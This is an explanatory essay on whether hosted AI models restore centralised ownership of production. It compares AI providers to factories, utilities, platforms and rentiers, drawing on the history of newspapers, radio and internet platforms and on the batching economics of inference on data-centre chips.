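# Centralised and decentralised control of AI: hosted models compared with factories, utilities and platforms

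## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

On 11 March 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an infrastructure conference in Washington that his company expects to sell intelligence "on a meter", much as utilities sell water and electricity. Much of this arrangement already exists. A few companies control the most capable AI models, which run in data centres, and everyone else pays to use them over the internet. One argument is that this restores an older order, in which a few people owned the costly machinery of production and others worked with it, or bought what it made, on the owners' terms. On this account, the open internet was an unusual interval because anyone could use their own equipment to publish to anyone else, and AI is now ending it.

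Altman meant the remark as a promise that intelligence would be abundant. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he says he wants it to become "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry, where he says it "didn't quite work". He said that if OpenAI has too little computing capacity, it will have to turn customers away, or the price will rise until only rich people can pay, or society will ration AI by central planning, which he thinks almost always goes badly. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* raised the prospect of people being unable to pay their intelligence bills and suggested that the company was preparing the ground for public subsidy. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Altman also conceded at the summit that AI is upsetting the balance between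 labour and capital and that nobody knows what to do about it.

### What happens when someone uses a hosted model

Altman described training a model as a huge number of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, working through data for weeks or months to produce "really just a file of numbers". Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Engineers call running the weights to answer a request inference.

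A hosted model's weights stay on machines belonging to the provider or a cloud company. A user's question goes to a data centre, where software splits it into tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Chips that hold the weights in memory then calculate the reply one token at a time. The provider sends the reply back to the user and counts the tokens in both the question and the reply.

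Businesses generally pay per million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, a reply of a thousand tokens costs one cent. Individuals more often pay a flat subscription. In *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, Ackerman (2026) puts this at $20 to $200 a month for Claude or ChatGPT. Altman expects every model provider's business to look like "selling tokens", at prices that vary with the size of the model and the amount of reasoning it does.

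Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays whether one person or a billion people use the model. The electricity and chip time for one more reply are a marginal cost, which providers reduce by batching, or processing many users' requests together. A company that charged only the marginal cost would never recover what it spent on training, so a price above marginal cost doesn't prove that the seller is exploiting anyone. Economists use the term economic rent more narrowly, for income above what is needed to keep a resource in use, which its owner earns by controlling something scarce.

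An AI company can own its models while other companies own the computers that run them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, owns its model weights but rents most of its computing capacity. It applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made its finances public. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The leased capacity is on other companies' balance sheets. Anthropic pays Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for space in two groups of data centres until May 2029, under a contract that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It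 Up*.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its commitments to suppliers continue. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic also plans to have its own data centres, which would give it ownership of more of this chain. Anyone who says that "the owners" of AI will set the terms has to specify whether they mean the owners of the weights, the chips, the buildings or the power supply.

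An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for others to download and run. It can also be hosted, since "open-weight" describes who may have the file and "hosted" describes where it runs, though people often treat the terms as opposites. The political scientist Thomas Hegghammer gives an example in *Are local LLMs worth it?* (2026). He spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards to run models at home, but the strongest open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are far too big for them. He rents those models from independent data centres for a tenth to a twentieth of what the flagship commercial models cost. He can switch to another host of the same model, which a user of Claude or ChatGPT can do only if the developer permits it.

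### Five claims

The argument that AI restores the old order has several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. Mass communication used to need capital that few people had. Reaching a large public took a printing works or a transmitter, and records of what these cost can confirm or refute the claim.
2. The internet removed that barrier. A personal computer and a connection became enough to publish, a change that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler made the centre of his history of networked media.
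3. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, brings the barrier back, because training and serving both favour scale. This is a claim about costs: a large operator must be able to build a model, or produce a token, much more cheaply than a small one.
4. Owners can therefore set terms and collect rent. Prices, profit margins and contract conditions are the evidence here.
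5. Nothing will soon disperse ownership again. This is a forecast, and cheaper hardware, better open-weight models or new law could each prove it wrong.

The first two claims are about communication, while the claim about scale is about producing something new. AI has not made it more expensive to put up a web page, but an ordinary person cannot own the machine that drafts the page, writes the program behind it or answers readers' questions. Someone who thinks of the internet mainly as a way to publish may find nothing lost, while someone who values it because people owned the tools they worked with will see a large change.

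More people can also gain access to AI while its ownership becomes more concentrated. In an October 2026 interview, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, Altman said that watching children of eight or ten make complete video games with AI reminded him of the early internet. These children own no share of the data centre, yet they can make things that a child with their own computer could not have made ten years earlier. The example shows that the ability to produce things is separate from ownership of the equipment. The worry about ownership remains, since the provider can change the price or withdraw the tool.

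The step from scale to rent also needs its own evidence. *Dream machine*, a June 2026 book on the creative economy, describes a loop in which the company with the most computing power produces at the lowest marginal cost, so it wins the most users, earns the most revenue and buys still more computing power. The book says this market tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) accepts that AI is becoming infrastructure but expects several providers, near-commodity prices and most of the value going to users. Both works assume expensive data centres, but large fixed costs alone do not settle whether one operator ends up with the market or several go on undercutting one another.

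A company could also earn rent without any advantage in production, because habit and reputation would let it charge more even if a rival could serve an equally good model at the same cost. In a July 2026 interview, which the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised in *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), Altman predicted that intelligence would gradually become a commodity. He said OpenAI's advantage lay in the scale of its computing, its ability to build more, and users' established workflows and familiarity with the brand.

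### Factory owner, utility, platform and rentier

Writers on AI reach for four economic figures, often in the same paragraph, and each goes with different expectations.

| Figure | What others pay for | Expected prices | Expected access | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory owner | Goods made with equipment they could not afford, or the chance to earn wages with it | Fall towards cost as rivals build factories | Open to whoever the owner will hire or sell to | The owner at first, buyers once rivals catch up |
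| Utility | A uniform service that feeds other activities | Similar for similar customers, and close to cost if law or competition keeps them there | General, on published terms | Users, who build on the service |
| Platform | Reaching other people or businesses | Low or zero for one group, with fees for another | Conditional on rules the platform can change | The platform and the parties it favours |
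| Rentier | Permission to use something scarce | As high as users will bear, whatever the cost | Limited to those who pay | The holder of the scarce thing |

*The Compute Estate*, a pseudonymous essay by vizierprime, draws the sharpest distinction between the factory owner and the rentier. Factories wear out, compete, and invite imitation when profits are high, while the holder of an estate earns income from position. The essay classes AI's computing infrastructure as an estate. *Stop calling it the cloud. It's a factory* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, classes it as a factory and blames hostility to data centres on public misunderstanding of that likeness. High profits should attract new builders and then shrink if the factory comparison is right, but they should last if the estate comparison is right.

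*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also expects a rent but assigns it to the trained model and the brand. In its account, competition holds down the return on chips because anyone can hire broadly similar ones, so the lasting markup goes elsewhere. The paper treats that rent as an assumption about the future, because the frontier labs were losing money when it appeared and did not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. It also counts the whole markup over the marginal cost of inference as rent, which is a generous definition because part of any such markup repays the cost of training.

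The word "utility" causes the most confusion, because Altman and the lawyers who study utilities mean different things by it. Altman meant a metered, general-purpose supply. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026), a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that the law never had a mechanical test for utilities, and that judges and legislators looked for a family resemblance. Utilities tend to be inputs to many other activities. They also tend to be services, which customers cannot resell as they could a good, and this gives the provider power over them. Something usually weakens competition too, such as natural monopoly, a service that becomes more valuable as more people join, or difficulty in switching. American law once applied such principles to railways, telephones, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths to stop abuses such as favouritism between similar customers. The law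 therefore had to impose near-cost prices and equal access, because metering did not guarantee them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* compares AI to an electricity grid on the grounds that competition will be strong, which is nearly the opposite of Sitaraman's reason for using the word "utility".

A platform earns money by acting as an intermediary between other parties. According to the Huxiu summary, Altman said that OpenAI will provide a platform and leave specialised applications to others, which would put the company between software makers and the model their products depend on. Token prices are a poor guide to this kind of power, because a platform can charge little and still decide which applications work well and on what conditions. One firm can be a utility to the person asking a question and a platform to the developer whose product answers it, so low prices for the user do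 not rule out control over the developer.

### Karpathy's comparisons and the shared mainframe

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, made several of these comparisons in a talk to students and founders in San Francisco, which Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, dates to 17 June 2025. He began with utilities. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he compared a lab's spending on training to building a grid, and serving the model to running one, with metered bills and customers who expect constant supply. He called the simultaneous failure of several models that month an "intelligence brownout". He added that the comparison is imperfect because software doesn't compete for physical space as electricity suppliers do, so a customer can keep half a dozen model providers and switch between them.

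He next compared language models to fabs, the factories that make computer chips. Both need very large investments and accumulate technical secrets inside a few firms, although he thought software was easier to copy and so harder to defend. He preferred a third comparison, to operating systems, because language models are complicated software that other people build on. He expected a few closed products to coexist with an open alternative, as Windows and macOS do with Linux.

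Karpathy then compared AI to computing in about the 1960s, when computers were so expensive that institutions kept them in one place and many users shared them through terminals. He argued that AI is centralised for the same reason, and that sharing makes sense because no single user can keep such a machine busy. The personal computing revolution "hasn't happened yet" because it would not be economical, he said, though he noticed that small desktop machines already ran some models well. In his notes to the talk, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote that models are distributed like utilities "for now".

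If he is right, centralisation may be a phase, and the forecast that nothing will soon disperse ownership would be wrong. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects a partial repetition, in which companies keep training the core models centrally while the parts that know a person's habits move onto that person's devices. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, reported some movement in that direction. In the research he summarised, the best model that people could run locally matched or beat a frontier model on 23.2% of everyday queries in 2023 and on 71.3% in 2025. Everyday queries are the easy part of the market, though. Hegghammer found that the gap between his home models and the best hosted ones grew after late 2025, when the ability to use tools over long tasks began to matter.

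*All Watched Over* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher on the blog Windows on Theory, points out a weakness in the parallel with the hobbyists of the 1970s. They benefited from a trend towards small, cheap machines, whereas AI systems are growing because they gain ability from more computing, data and power. The post concludes that a few owners might capture all the value, but that laws and institutions can still prevent this. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, are more worried about the concentration of power but less sure that AI will keep depending on large data centres. They think the rush to build these centres could end like the fibre-optic bubble of the early 2000s if users move to smaller models on their own devices.

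Altman opposes people running AI on their own computers because he considers it inefficient. He said in October 2026 that, with memory chips scarce, it is "quite terrible" for everyone to keep a share of the world's supply in a home computer, and he favoured "maximum utilization in the cloud" instead (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI*). Karpathy uses the same reasoning to explain the shared mainframe, and Altman uses it to argue for keeping it. The argument applies as long as hardware is scarce and most home machines would sit idle.

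## Was the open internet an exception?

Karpathy's comparison with shared mainframes reaches back about sixty years. Yochai Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) begins its history of the same problem in the 1830s, with newspapers. It argues that from about the middle of the nineteenth century, reaching a large public required more and more physical capital, first for mechanical presses and the telegraph, and later for radio and television transmitters, cable, satellites and the mainframe computer. Whoever paid for such equipment had to justify the expense, so news and culture came mostly from businesses in market economies and from the state elsewhere. Benkler calls this arrangement the industrial information economy, and people who think AI is restoring an older order usually have something like it in mind.

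### What it cost to start a newspaper

Benkler's clearest evidence is the rising cost of starting a mass-circulation daily newspaper in New York. James Gordon Bennett founded the *Herald* in 1835 with $500, or about $10,400 in 2005 dollars. A similar venture needed between $5,000 and $10,000 ($106,000 to $212,000) by 1840 and $100,000 (about $2.38 million) by 1850, a roughly two hundredfold increase in fifteen years.

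Faster presses explain part of the rise. A hand press printed about 250 sheets an hour and the early steam presses 500 to 1,000, while the Hoe rotary press of 1846 printed 12,000. Publishers also hired professional staff and bought news by telegraph from agencies such as the Associated Press. An expensive press pays for itself only if it prints many copies, so publishers sold papers for a penny, filled them with police-court stories and hoaxes, and sold advertising. AI developers similarly need heavy use of their models to recover the cost of training.

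The figures cover only one kind of publication, probably the most expensive. They support the claim that few people had the capital to reach a mass audience, but plenty of people could still print a pamphlet or a small weekly.

In Benkler's account, cheap computers and networks reversed the trend. By 2006 roughly a billion people owned the material means of producing and distributing information, several orders of magnitude more than two decades earlier. He said in the talk that producing information was no less capital-intensive than before, but that people now owned the capital, in the form of the computers on their desks. About 4.5 million of them lent spare computing time to SETI@home, which analysed data from radio telescopes. Volunteers also wrote Apache, which held about 70% of the market for web-server software, well ahead of Microsoft. In *A Moment of Opportunity and Challenge*,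 the book's opening chapter, Benkler wrote that connected people already have the capital to make anything that needs only creativity, a computer and a network connection.

He didn't think this was secure. He wrote that the new ways of producing things would spread "if permitted", and he described established companies fighting them through copyright, telecommunications law and even the rules for registering domain names.

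### Wu's Cycle

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, coined the phrase "net neutrality" for the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. In *The Master Switch* (2010), he argues that information industries swing between open and closed. This pattern, which he calls the Cycle, makes the open internet look less unusual. Mueller's (2011) review of the book quotes Wu's definition, in which an industry goes from "somebody's hobby to somebody's industry" and from a free channel to one that a single corporation or cartel controls.

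In a January 2011 talk reported by Harvard Law School, Wu explained how this happens. A new invention brings ten or fifteen years of easy entry and high hopes. After that, customers want something more reliable and less amateurish, and a mogul arrives who can supply it. AT&T offered telephone connections that worked all the time, and NBC offered better radio programmes. Paramount's founder brought film production, distribution and theatres under one company, which in Wu's account led to sound and colour. Customers got a very good product but could not see some of what they had lost. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Labs, invented an answering machine and magnetic tape, and the company shelved both because its executives feared that recording devices would make Americans abandon the telephone. Eventually a new technology or the government breaks the monopoly, and the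 industry opens again.

Benkler describes the internet as an interruption of 150 years of industrial media, while Wu describes it as the latest of several open periods, each of which ended. In Wu's account, a closed period that followed the open internet should end too.

Several reviewers of *The Master Switch* enjoyed Wu's stories but doubted his theory. The Princeton sociologist Paul Starr wrote in The American Prospect that a cycle needs a cause, and that Wu never supplies one. Wu treats the Cycle at different points as a law of all history, a feature of capitalism and a peculiarity of information industries. His cases come from the United States in the twentieth century, and Starr noted that book publishing does not follow the pattern. Starr also found that "open" and "closed" change meaning between chapters. For example, Wu describes a second closing of the film industry in the 1980s,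 but it brought no censorship like that of the 1930s. Mueller couldn't tell whether Wu blamed the economics of information industries or bad policy decisions, and thought the book could support either answer. Faris (2011) added that a simple contrast between open and closed can miss cases where constraints help people express themselves.

Mueller's question matters for AI because if economies of scale close industries, they may well close the AI industry whatever governments do, but if policy closes industries, it can also keep them open.

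Before these reviews appeared, Wu had addressed one part of the problem, whether the Cycle is inevitable. At the Harvard talk, Benkler asked him how people might resist it. Wu replied that he did not consider it inevitable, though resisting it might mean overcoming very deep habits, such as the desire for convenience. His answer did not settle what causes the Cycle.

Wu's later book, *The Age of Extraction* (2025), comes closer to explaining why industries close. On a Brookings podcast, Turner Lee and Wu's *The Age of Extraction* (2025), he said that marketplaces trap people because buyers and sellers each go where the other group is, so neither can easily leave alone. This explains well why an online marketplace closes. It works less well for film, where one company bought up the stages between the studio and the audience, and it doesn't explain why a closed industry should ever reopen.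 For that Wu relies on history. He expects challengers to keep arriving, and he told Cox (2025), in *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, that concentrated power eventually provokes a reaction.

### How earlier open media closed

Radio is the best test of whether the internet was exceptional, because it began as an open medium and became closed within a few years. Benkler treats it as the one serious chance before the internet for mass media to develop differently. The US Department of Commerce issued its first five broadcasting licences in November 1921 and another 453 in the next eight months. Universities, churches, unions and local shops ran stations. By the end of 1922, 74 colleges and universities were on the air, and the University of Nebraska was broadcasting lectures for credit. Thousands of amateurs also broadcast, since a transmitter with a local range was fairly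 cheap.

The structure that replaced this was largely in place by 1926, only partly because of the price of equipment. RCA, General Electric and AT&T had pooled their patents in 1920 and divided the market, and Westinghouse soon forced its way into the pool. In 1922 the Department of Commerce, under Herbert Hoover, barred amateurs from broadcasting news, music or speeches. It then reserved a new frequency for stations that transmitted at 500 to 1,000 watts and did not play records. Small broadcasters could not afford the transmitters or the live performers, so the rule created a capital requirement. The department stopped issuing licences in 1925, after which commercial companies bought out some religious and educational stations. Under the Radio Act of 1927, network affiliates received 21 of the 24 "clear channels", frequencies on which one station could reach a wide area without interference.

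Some rationing was unavoidable, because two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Websites don't have this problem, which is one reason to expect the web to stay open longer than radio did. Radio also lacked a way to pay for programmes. A committee of New York businessmen asked the public for donations in 1924, but raised so little that it gave the money back. AT&T found the solution almost by accident when it linked stations by cable to a New York station that sold airtime. That station became the centre of one of NBC's two networks in 1926, and advertising paid for American broadcasting from then on.

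The American press had been open even earlier. In 1840 the United States, with 17 million people, had a higher weekly newspaper circulation than Europe, with 233 million people. Americans were unusually literate, and the government subsidised postage and mostly tolerated criticism. English printers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had similar, cheap presses but much less freedom, because the state opposed an open press. A guild monopoly kept its members compliant with the Crown, and after it ended the government used libel prosecutions, stamp taxes and bribery.

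| Medium in the United States | Who took part early on | What narrowed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Small local publishers, up to the 1830s | The cost of fast presses, telegraph news and professional staff |
| Telephone | Independent local companies, from the 1890s | AT&T's monopoly, from around 1920 |
| Film | Many small and varied producers | Common ownership of production, distribution and theatres |
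| Radio | Churches, colleges, shops and amateurs, from 1920 to about 1926 | Patents, licensing rules and advertising-funded networks |

Newspapers are the only clear case here in which control became centralised mainly because of the price of equipment. The argument about AI relies on the same mechanism, so newspapers are its best precedent. Radio's history suggests that patents and licensing can centralise control faster, even while equipment is cheap.

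The internet was not the first open medium, and the centralised media system it displaced was only about 150 years old. But it was much larger than early radio, which had a few hundred stations and some thousands of amateurs, while Benkler counted about a billion people with the means to publish.

### The public decisions behind the open internet

The cheap personal computer was not enough by itself, just as the cheap printing press had not been. Starr pointed out that the US Post Office was a government monopoly, yet it helped free expression because Congress subsidised the delivery of newspapers whatever their politics. AT&T's telephone monopoly did not reduce free expression, because common-carrier rules required it to treat all customers and their messages alike. Starr also criticised Wu for leaving out the Defense Department, which paid for the creation of the internet and most early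 work on electronics and computers, and also set standards.

*Is Antitrust Enough?* (Eby, 2026) describes two later decisions. In a series of rulings known as the Computer Inquiries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required AT&T to give other companies equal access to its lines, which let small online services build businesses on a network they did not own. In 1995 the government shut down NSFNET, the public research network that had carried much of the early internet, and private companies took over. The World Wide Web runs on top of the internet, and The American Prospect (2025) traces the web's commitment to openness to the principle of universality held by its inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, who wanted knowledge to circulate freely.

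In the period that people now remember as open, millions of people published over wires that belonged to a few telephone companies. They could do so because the law limited what the owners could refuse to carry. This weakens the argument that concentrated ownership leads to closed access.

### How platforms concentrated the internet

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, told the European Parliament that today's large platforms championed openness while they were growing (*From open internet to open intelligence*, Brookings, 2026). Open standards let them launch products without permission, and open access to broadband let those products reach customers. Once the companies were dominant, their own systems became more closed and harder for customers to leave. Wheeler compared openness to a ladder that the companies climbed and then pulled up behind them. The underlying standards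 stayed open, and anyone could still put up a website, but most people came to reach websites through companies that set their own rules.

Search shows why this happened. Publishing became cheap, but people had no more time to read, so somebody had to choose what they saw. In his talk, Benkler praised Google for ranking pages by counting the links that people had made for their own reasons. He contrasted it with Overture, a search service that put the highest bidder first. Payment has since become much more important. On CIGI's podcast *Convenience Costs*, recorded in November 2025, Wu said that Amazon sellers now bid against each other for sponsored places because buyers rarely find them otherwise, and that these places earned the company $57 billion in 2024. A banana-phone maker can still open an online shop for very little, but paying to be found may take most of the profit.

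Google came to dominate search, and according to Eby it spends $26 billion a year to maintain that position. Two federal judges have found it to be an illegal monopolist, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither broke it up (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

Social networks concentrated because each new member makes a network more useful to the others. Facebook also bought two potential rivals, Instagram and WhatsApp, with little resistance from regulators at the time. Arun (2026), in *Restricting Platform Creep*, argues that the influence of such companies now extends well beyond their own services to the press, universities and the debate about how to regulate them, and that antitrust law alone therefore cannot deal with them.

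App stores and cloud hosting added two more points of control. Apple takes 15 to 30% of most digital revenue from iPhone apps, and three companies hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Wheeler. Eby gives the example of WikiLeaks. After it released American diplomatic cables in 2010, Amazon removed it from its servers, Apple withdrew its app and PayPal cut off its payments. Eby attributes this to implicit government pressure, not an explicit order. WikiLeaks had all the equipment that Benkler's publisher needed, but it also depended on services that others owned.

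Wu and Eby disagree about when the platforms changed. Wu thinks they began with sincere ideals and dates the turn to 2013, when Google bought Waze, a mapping service that relied on contributions from its users. Eby asks why Wu doesn't choose 1999, when Google took money from venture capitalists who expected a large return, or 2004, when it sold shares to the public. Eby thinks investors built the platforms to concentrate from the start. Both can be partly right, since Amazon charged sellers low fees until about 2012, but investors had expected large returns long before then. Eby's argument is more worrying for AI, because AI companies have raised far more money than Google had, and their investors also expect a return.

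### Which costs AI raises again

Generative AI arrived on an internet that was already concentrated, and some of the same companies are building it. Wheeler thinks they will repeat what they did with the internet. He warns that a few firms could use their control of data, computing power or the models themselves to hold back everyone else. He cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) adds that model providers can also compete with the software makers who pay for access to their models.

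Wu is less certain about which way AI will go. On the Brookings podcast, he said AI could challenge the big platforms and force them to improve. His main worry is that the platforms will buy off the challengers and use AI as another way to keep users from leaving. He told Cox that companies may use people's emotional attachment to AI for the same purpose.

Wu's theory of platforms covers only part of the hosted AI business. In *An Excerpt from The Age of Extraction*, he says that a platform's power differs from a landowner's or manufacturer's because it comes from hosting other people's activity, not from producing anything. A hosted AI model also produces the text or program the customer wanted, so its provider has some of the manufacturer's power as well as the platform's.

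In April 2026 Benkler moderated *AI and the Concentration of Power*, a discussion at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center with Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work at OpenAI. Hitzig worries that AI systems will capture the practical knowledge that workers and local communities now hold, and that power will move with it. This would concentrate knowledge that Benkler's account left widely spread. In his talk, Benkler called human experience the other main input into information production, alongside computers, and said that nobody could fully pass it on, however detailed the manual.

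AI leaves copying and distribution as cheap as the internet made them, but it again raises the cost of owning the best equipment for producing work. The comparison with 1850 is imperfect, because starting a newspaper then took $100,000, while a subscriber today can use a frontier model for $20 a month. Subscribers lose independence more than access, since someone else owns the equipment.

AI also reduces the skill needed to make something good, which the internet mostly left unchanged. Benkler's volunteers could pool their skills, but somebody still had to know how to program. Altman described children making video games without needing to know how to program.

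Being found online was never easy, and AI may make it harder. People are starting to use personal AI agents to book restaurants and tennis courts, compare health insurance and register with doctors. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that a few companies could end up controlling these agents and gain extraordinary power. A search engine shows its user a page of results, but an agent that books a table has to pick one restaurant, and the others may never learn that they were considered.

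## Why large data centres can serve models more cheaply than small owners

Karpathy and Altman both defend shared AI machines on the grounds that a private one would sit idle most of the day. A chip that serves one person is also very inefficient while it is working, because of the way language models produce text.

### Sharing one read of the weights

A model writes its reply one token at a time. To choose each token, the chip multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the model's weights. The fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic units holds only about 50 megabytes on an H100, the NVIDIA chip in the examples below. The weights of even a modest model are hundreds of times larger, so the chip has to read them from its main memory for every token. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, and the chip reads all 16 gigabytes a thousand times to write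 a thousand-token reply.

Reading a model's weights takes much longer than the arithmetic that follows, but several requests can share each read. The chip reads a portion of the weights once and applies it to the text of every request before reading the next portion. Providers process requests in batches because reading then takes the same time for a hundred requests as for one, while the amount of arithmetic grows with each request.

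Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which one chip holds the whole model and the conversations are short:

chip-seconds per token = max( pN / (bB), 2N / C )

Here N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and p is the number of bytes in each. The batch size, b, is the number of requests the chip handles together. B is the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory per second, and C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second.

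The term pN/(bB) is the time to read all the weights, divided among the b requests that share each read. The term 2N/C is the time to do one token's arithmetic, at about two operations per weight. The formula uses the larger of the two because a chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower job determines the total time.

With a small batch, reading sets the pace, and each additional request makes every token cheaper. This continues until the two times are equal:

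pN / (bB) = 2N / C, which gives b* = pC / (2B)

Erdil calls b* the optimal batch size. N cancels out, so in this simple case b* depends on the chip and the precision of the weights but not on the size of the model. Below b*, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory. Larger batches slow everyone's reply without lowering the cost per token.

### One user against 295

NVIDIA lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes a second and its 16-bit arithmetic speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. The arithmetic figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero. Without it, the speed is half as high, according to the chip's datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024). An ordinary language model has few zeros to skip, so the right figure is about 989 trillion.

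For the model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds, so a chip with a single user spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory. The efficient batch, at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, is 2 × 989 / (2 × 3.35), or about 295 requests.

A lone user receives about 209 tokens a second. Each of the 295 users in a full batch receives the same, so together they get about 62,000 tokens a second from the same chip. Erdil assumes that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour. At that price, a million tokens cost the lone user about $2.65 and the full batch less than one cent.

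This is an idealised bound. Chips don't sustain their advertised speeds, and Erdil assumes they reach 70% of the arithmetic speed and 75% of the memory speed. That raises the lone user's cost to about $3.50 and the full batch's to about 1.3 cents, so the gap hardly changes. The simple formula also leaves out the time chips spend reading a separate record of each user's conversation, and exchanging data when several chips share a model. Both make large batches less attractive.

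Real prices in 2024 fell between the two extremes. Erdil cites figures from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks AI services, for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight Meta model of this size. The fastest host using NVIDIA chips charged 20 cents per million tokens, about a thirteenth of the lone user's cost and 22 times the cost with a full batch.

Profit explains little of the gap between 20 cents and one cent, since Erdil estimates that hosts charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent. Speed probably explains more. The host delivered about 400 tokens a second to each user, nearly twice the formula's maximum for one H100 serving a single user. A host can reach such speeds by spreading the model over several chips, but each chip then produces fewer tokens.

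Costs have since fallen for larger models too. NVIDIA quotes April 2026 benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A million tokens cost about 9 cents on the H100 and 2 cents on the newer B200, though the two chips ran different software. NVIDIA has an interest in selling its new chip, but a small owner who keeps an old chip for years does fall behind a provider that replaces its chips.

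### Larger models need more users

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so Erdil's fuller model accounts for communication between chips. It also assumes that customers will pay much more for speed, and gives the following efficient arrangements, all on H100s at $2 an hour.

| Model | Chips working together | Requests at once | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
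| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 136 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 213 | 61 | $4.53 |

The GPT-4 row uses outside analysts' description of the model, since OpenAI has not published its design. All four rows assume that a small model drafts the text and the large one checks it, which speeds up replies.

Fifty-four H100s cost about $950,000 a year at this price, and the owner needs 247 simultaneous requests at all times to justify the expense. Few households or small firms have that much work, even if they could afford the GPUs.

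DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs so many chips partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It divides most of its weights among 256 groups, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, which reduces the arithmetic. But different requests use different experts, so processing a large batch may require reading nearly all the weights from memory. Aleph Alpha concludes that the provider therefore needs many more users to reach the same economy of scale.

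The chips read about 18 times as many weights as they use for each token, so by the simple formula the efficient batch is also about 18 times as large, or roughly 5,400 requests. Erdil's figure of 247 is much lower because customers in his model pay for speed and because big batches slow down the traffic between chips. A provider whose customers can wait has reason to build far larger batches, which a small owner is even less able to match.

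### Keeping the machines busy

Batching determines how much a chip produces while it works. The owner also pays for the hours when it has nothing to do:

cost per token = hourly cost / (tokens per hour at full load × share of time busy)

With a full batch, the H100's cost per million tokens is 0.9 cents if it is always busy, 1.8 cents if it is busy half the time and 9 cents if it is busy a tenth of the time. The share of time it is busy is comparable to what electricity companies call a power station's load factor.

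The extra costs of idle time and small batches multiply. Suppose one person rents an H100 for a day at $48 and generates 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The chip is busy for eight minutes, and the tokens cost $480 per million. Renting by the hour or buying a cheaper card would be more sensible, but the example shows why a private data-centre chip makes so little sense for one user.

A large provider can fill the idle hours with users in other parts of the world. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found that demand within a single region varied over the day by a factor of between 2.9 and 32.6. Because peaks came at different hours in different time zones, combined demand across five regions varied by a factor of only 1.29. In theory, a provider that buys enough chips for the worldwide peak would spend 40.5% less than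 one that buys enough for each region's own peak. The working system that Xia and colleagues built to move requests between regions cut costs by 25%.

Older internet services had less to gain from this kind of worldwide pooling. A web page or search result takes a few tens of milliseconds to produce, and sending the request to another continent can add up to 200 milliseconds, so companies usually handle such requests near the user. A language model often takes several seconds to reply, so the extra delay matters much less.

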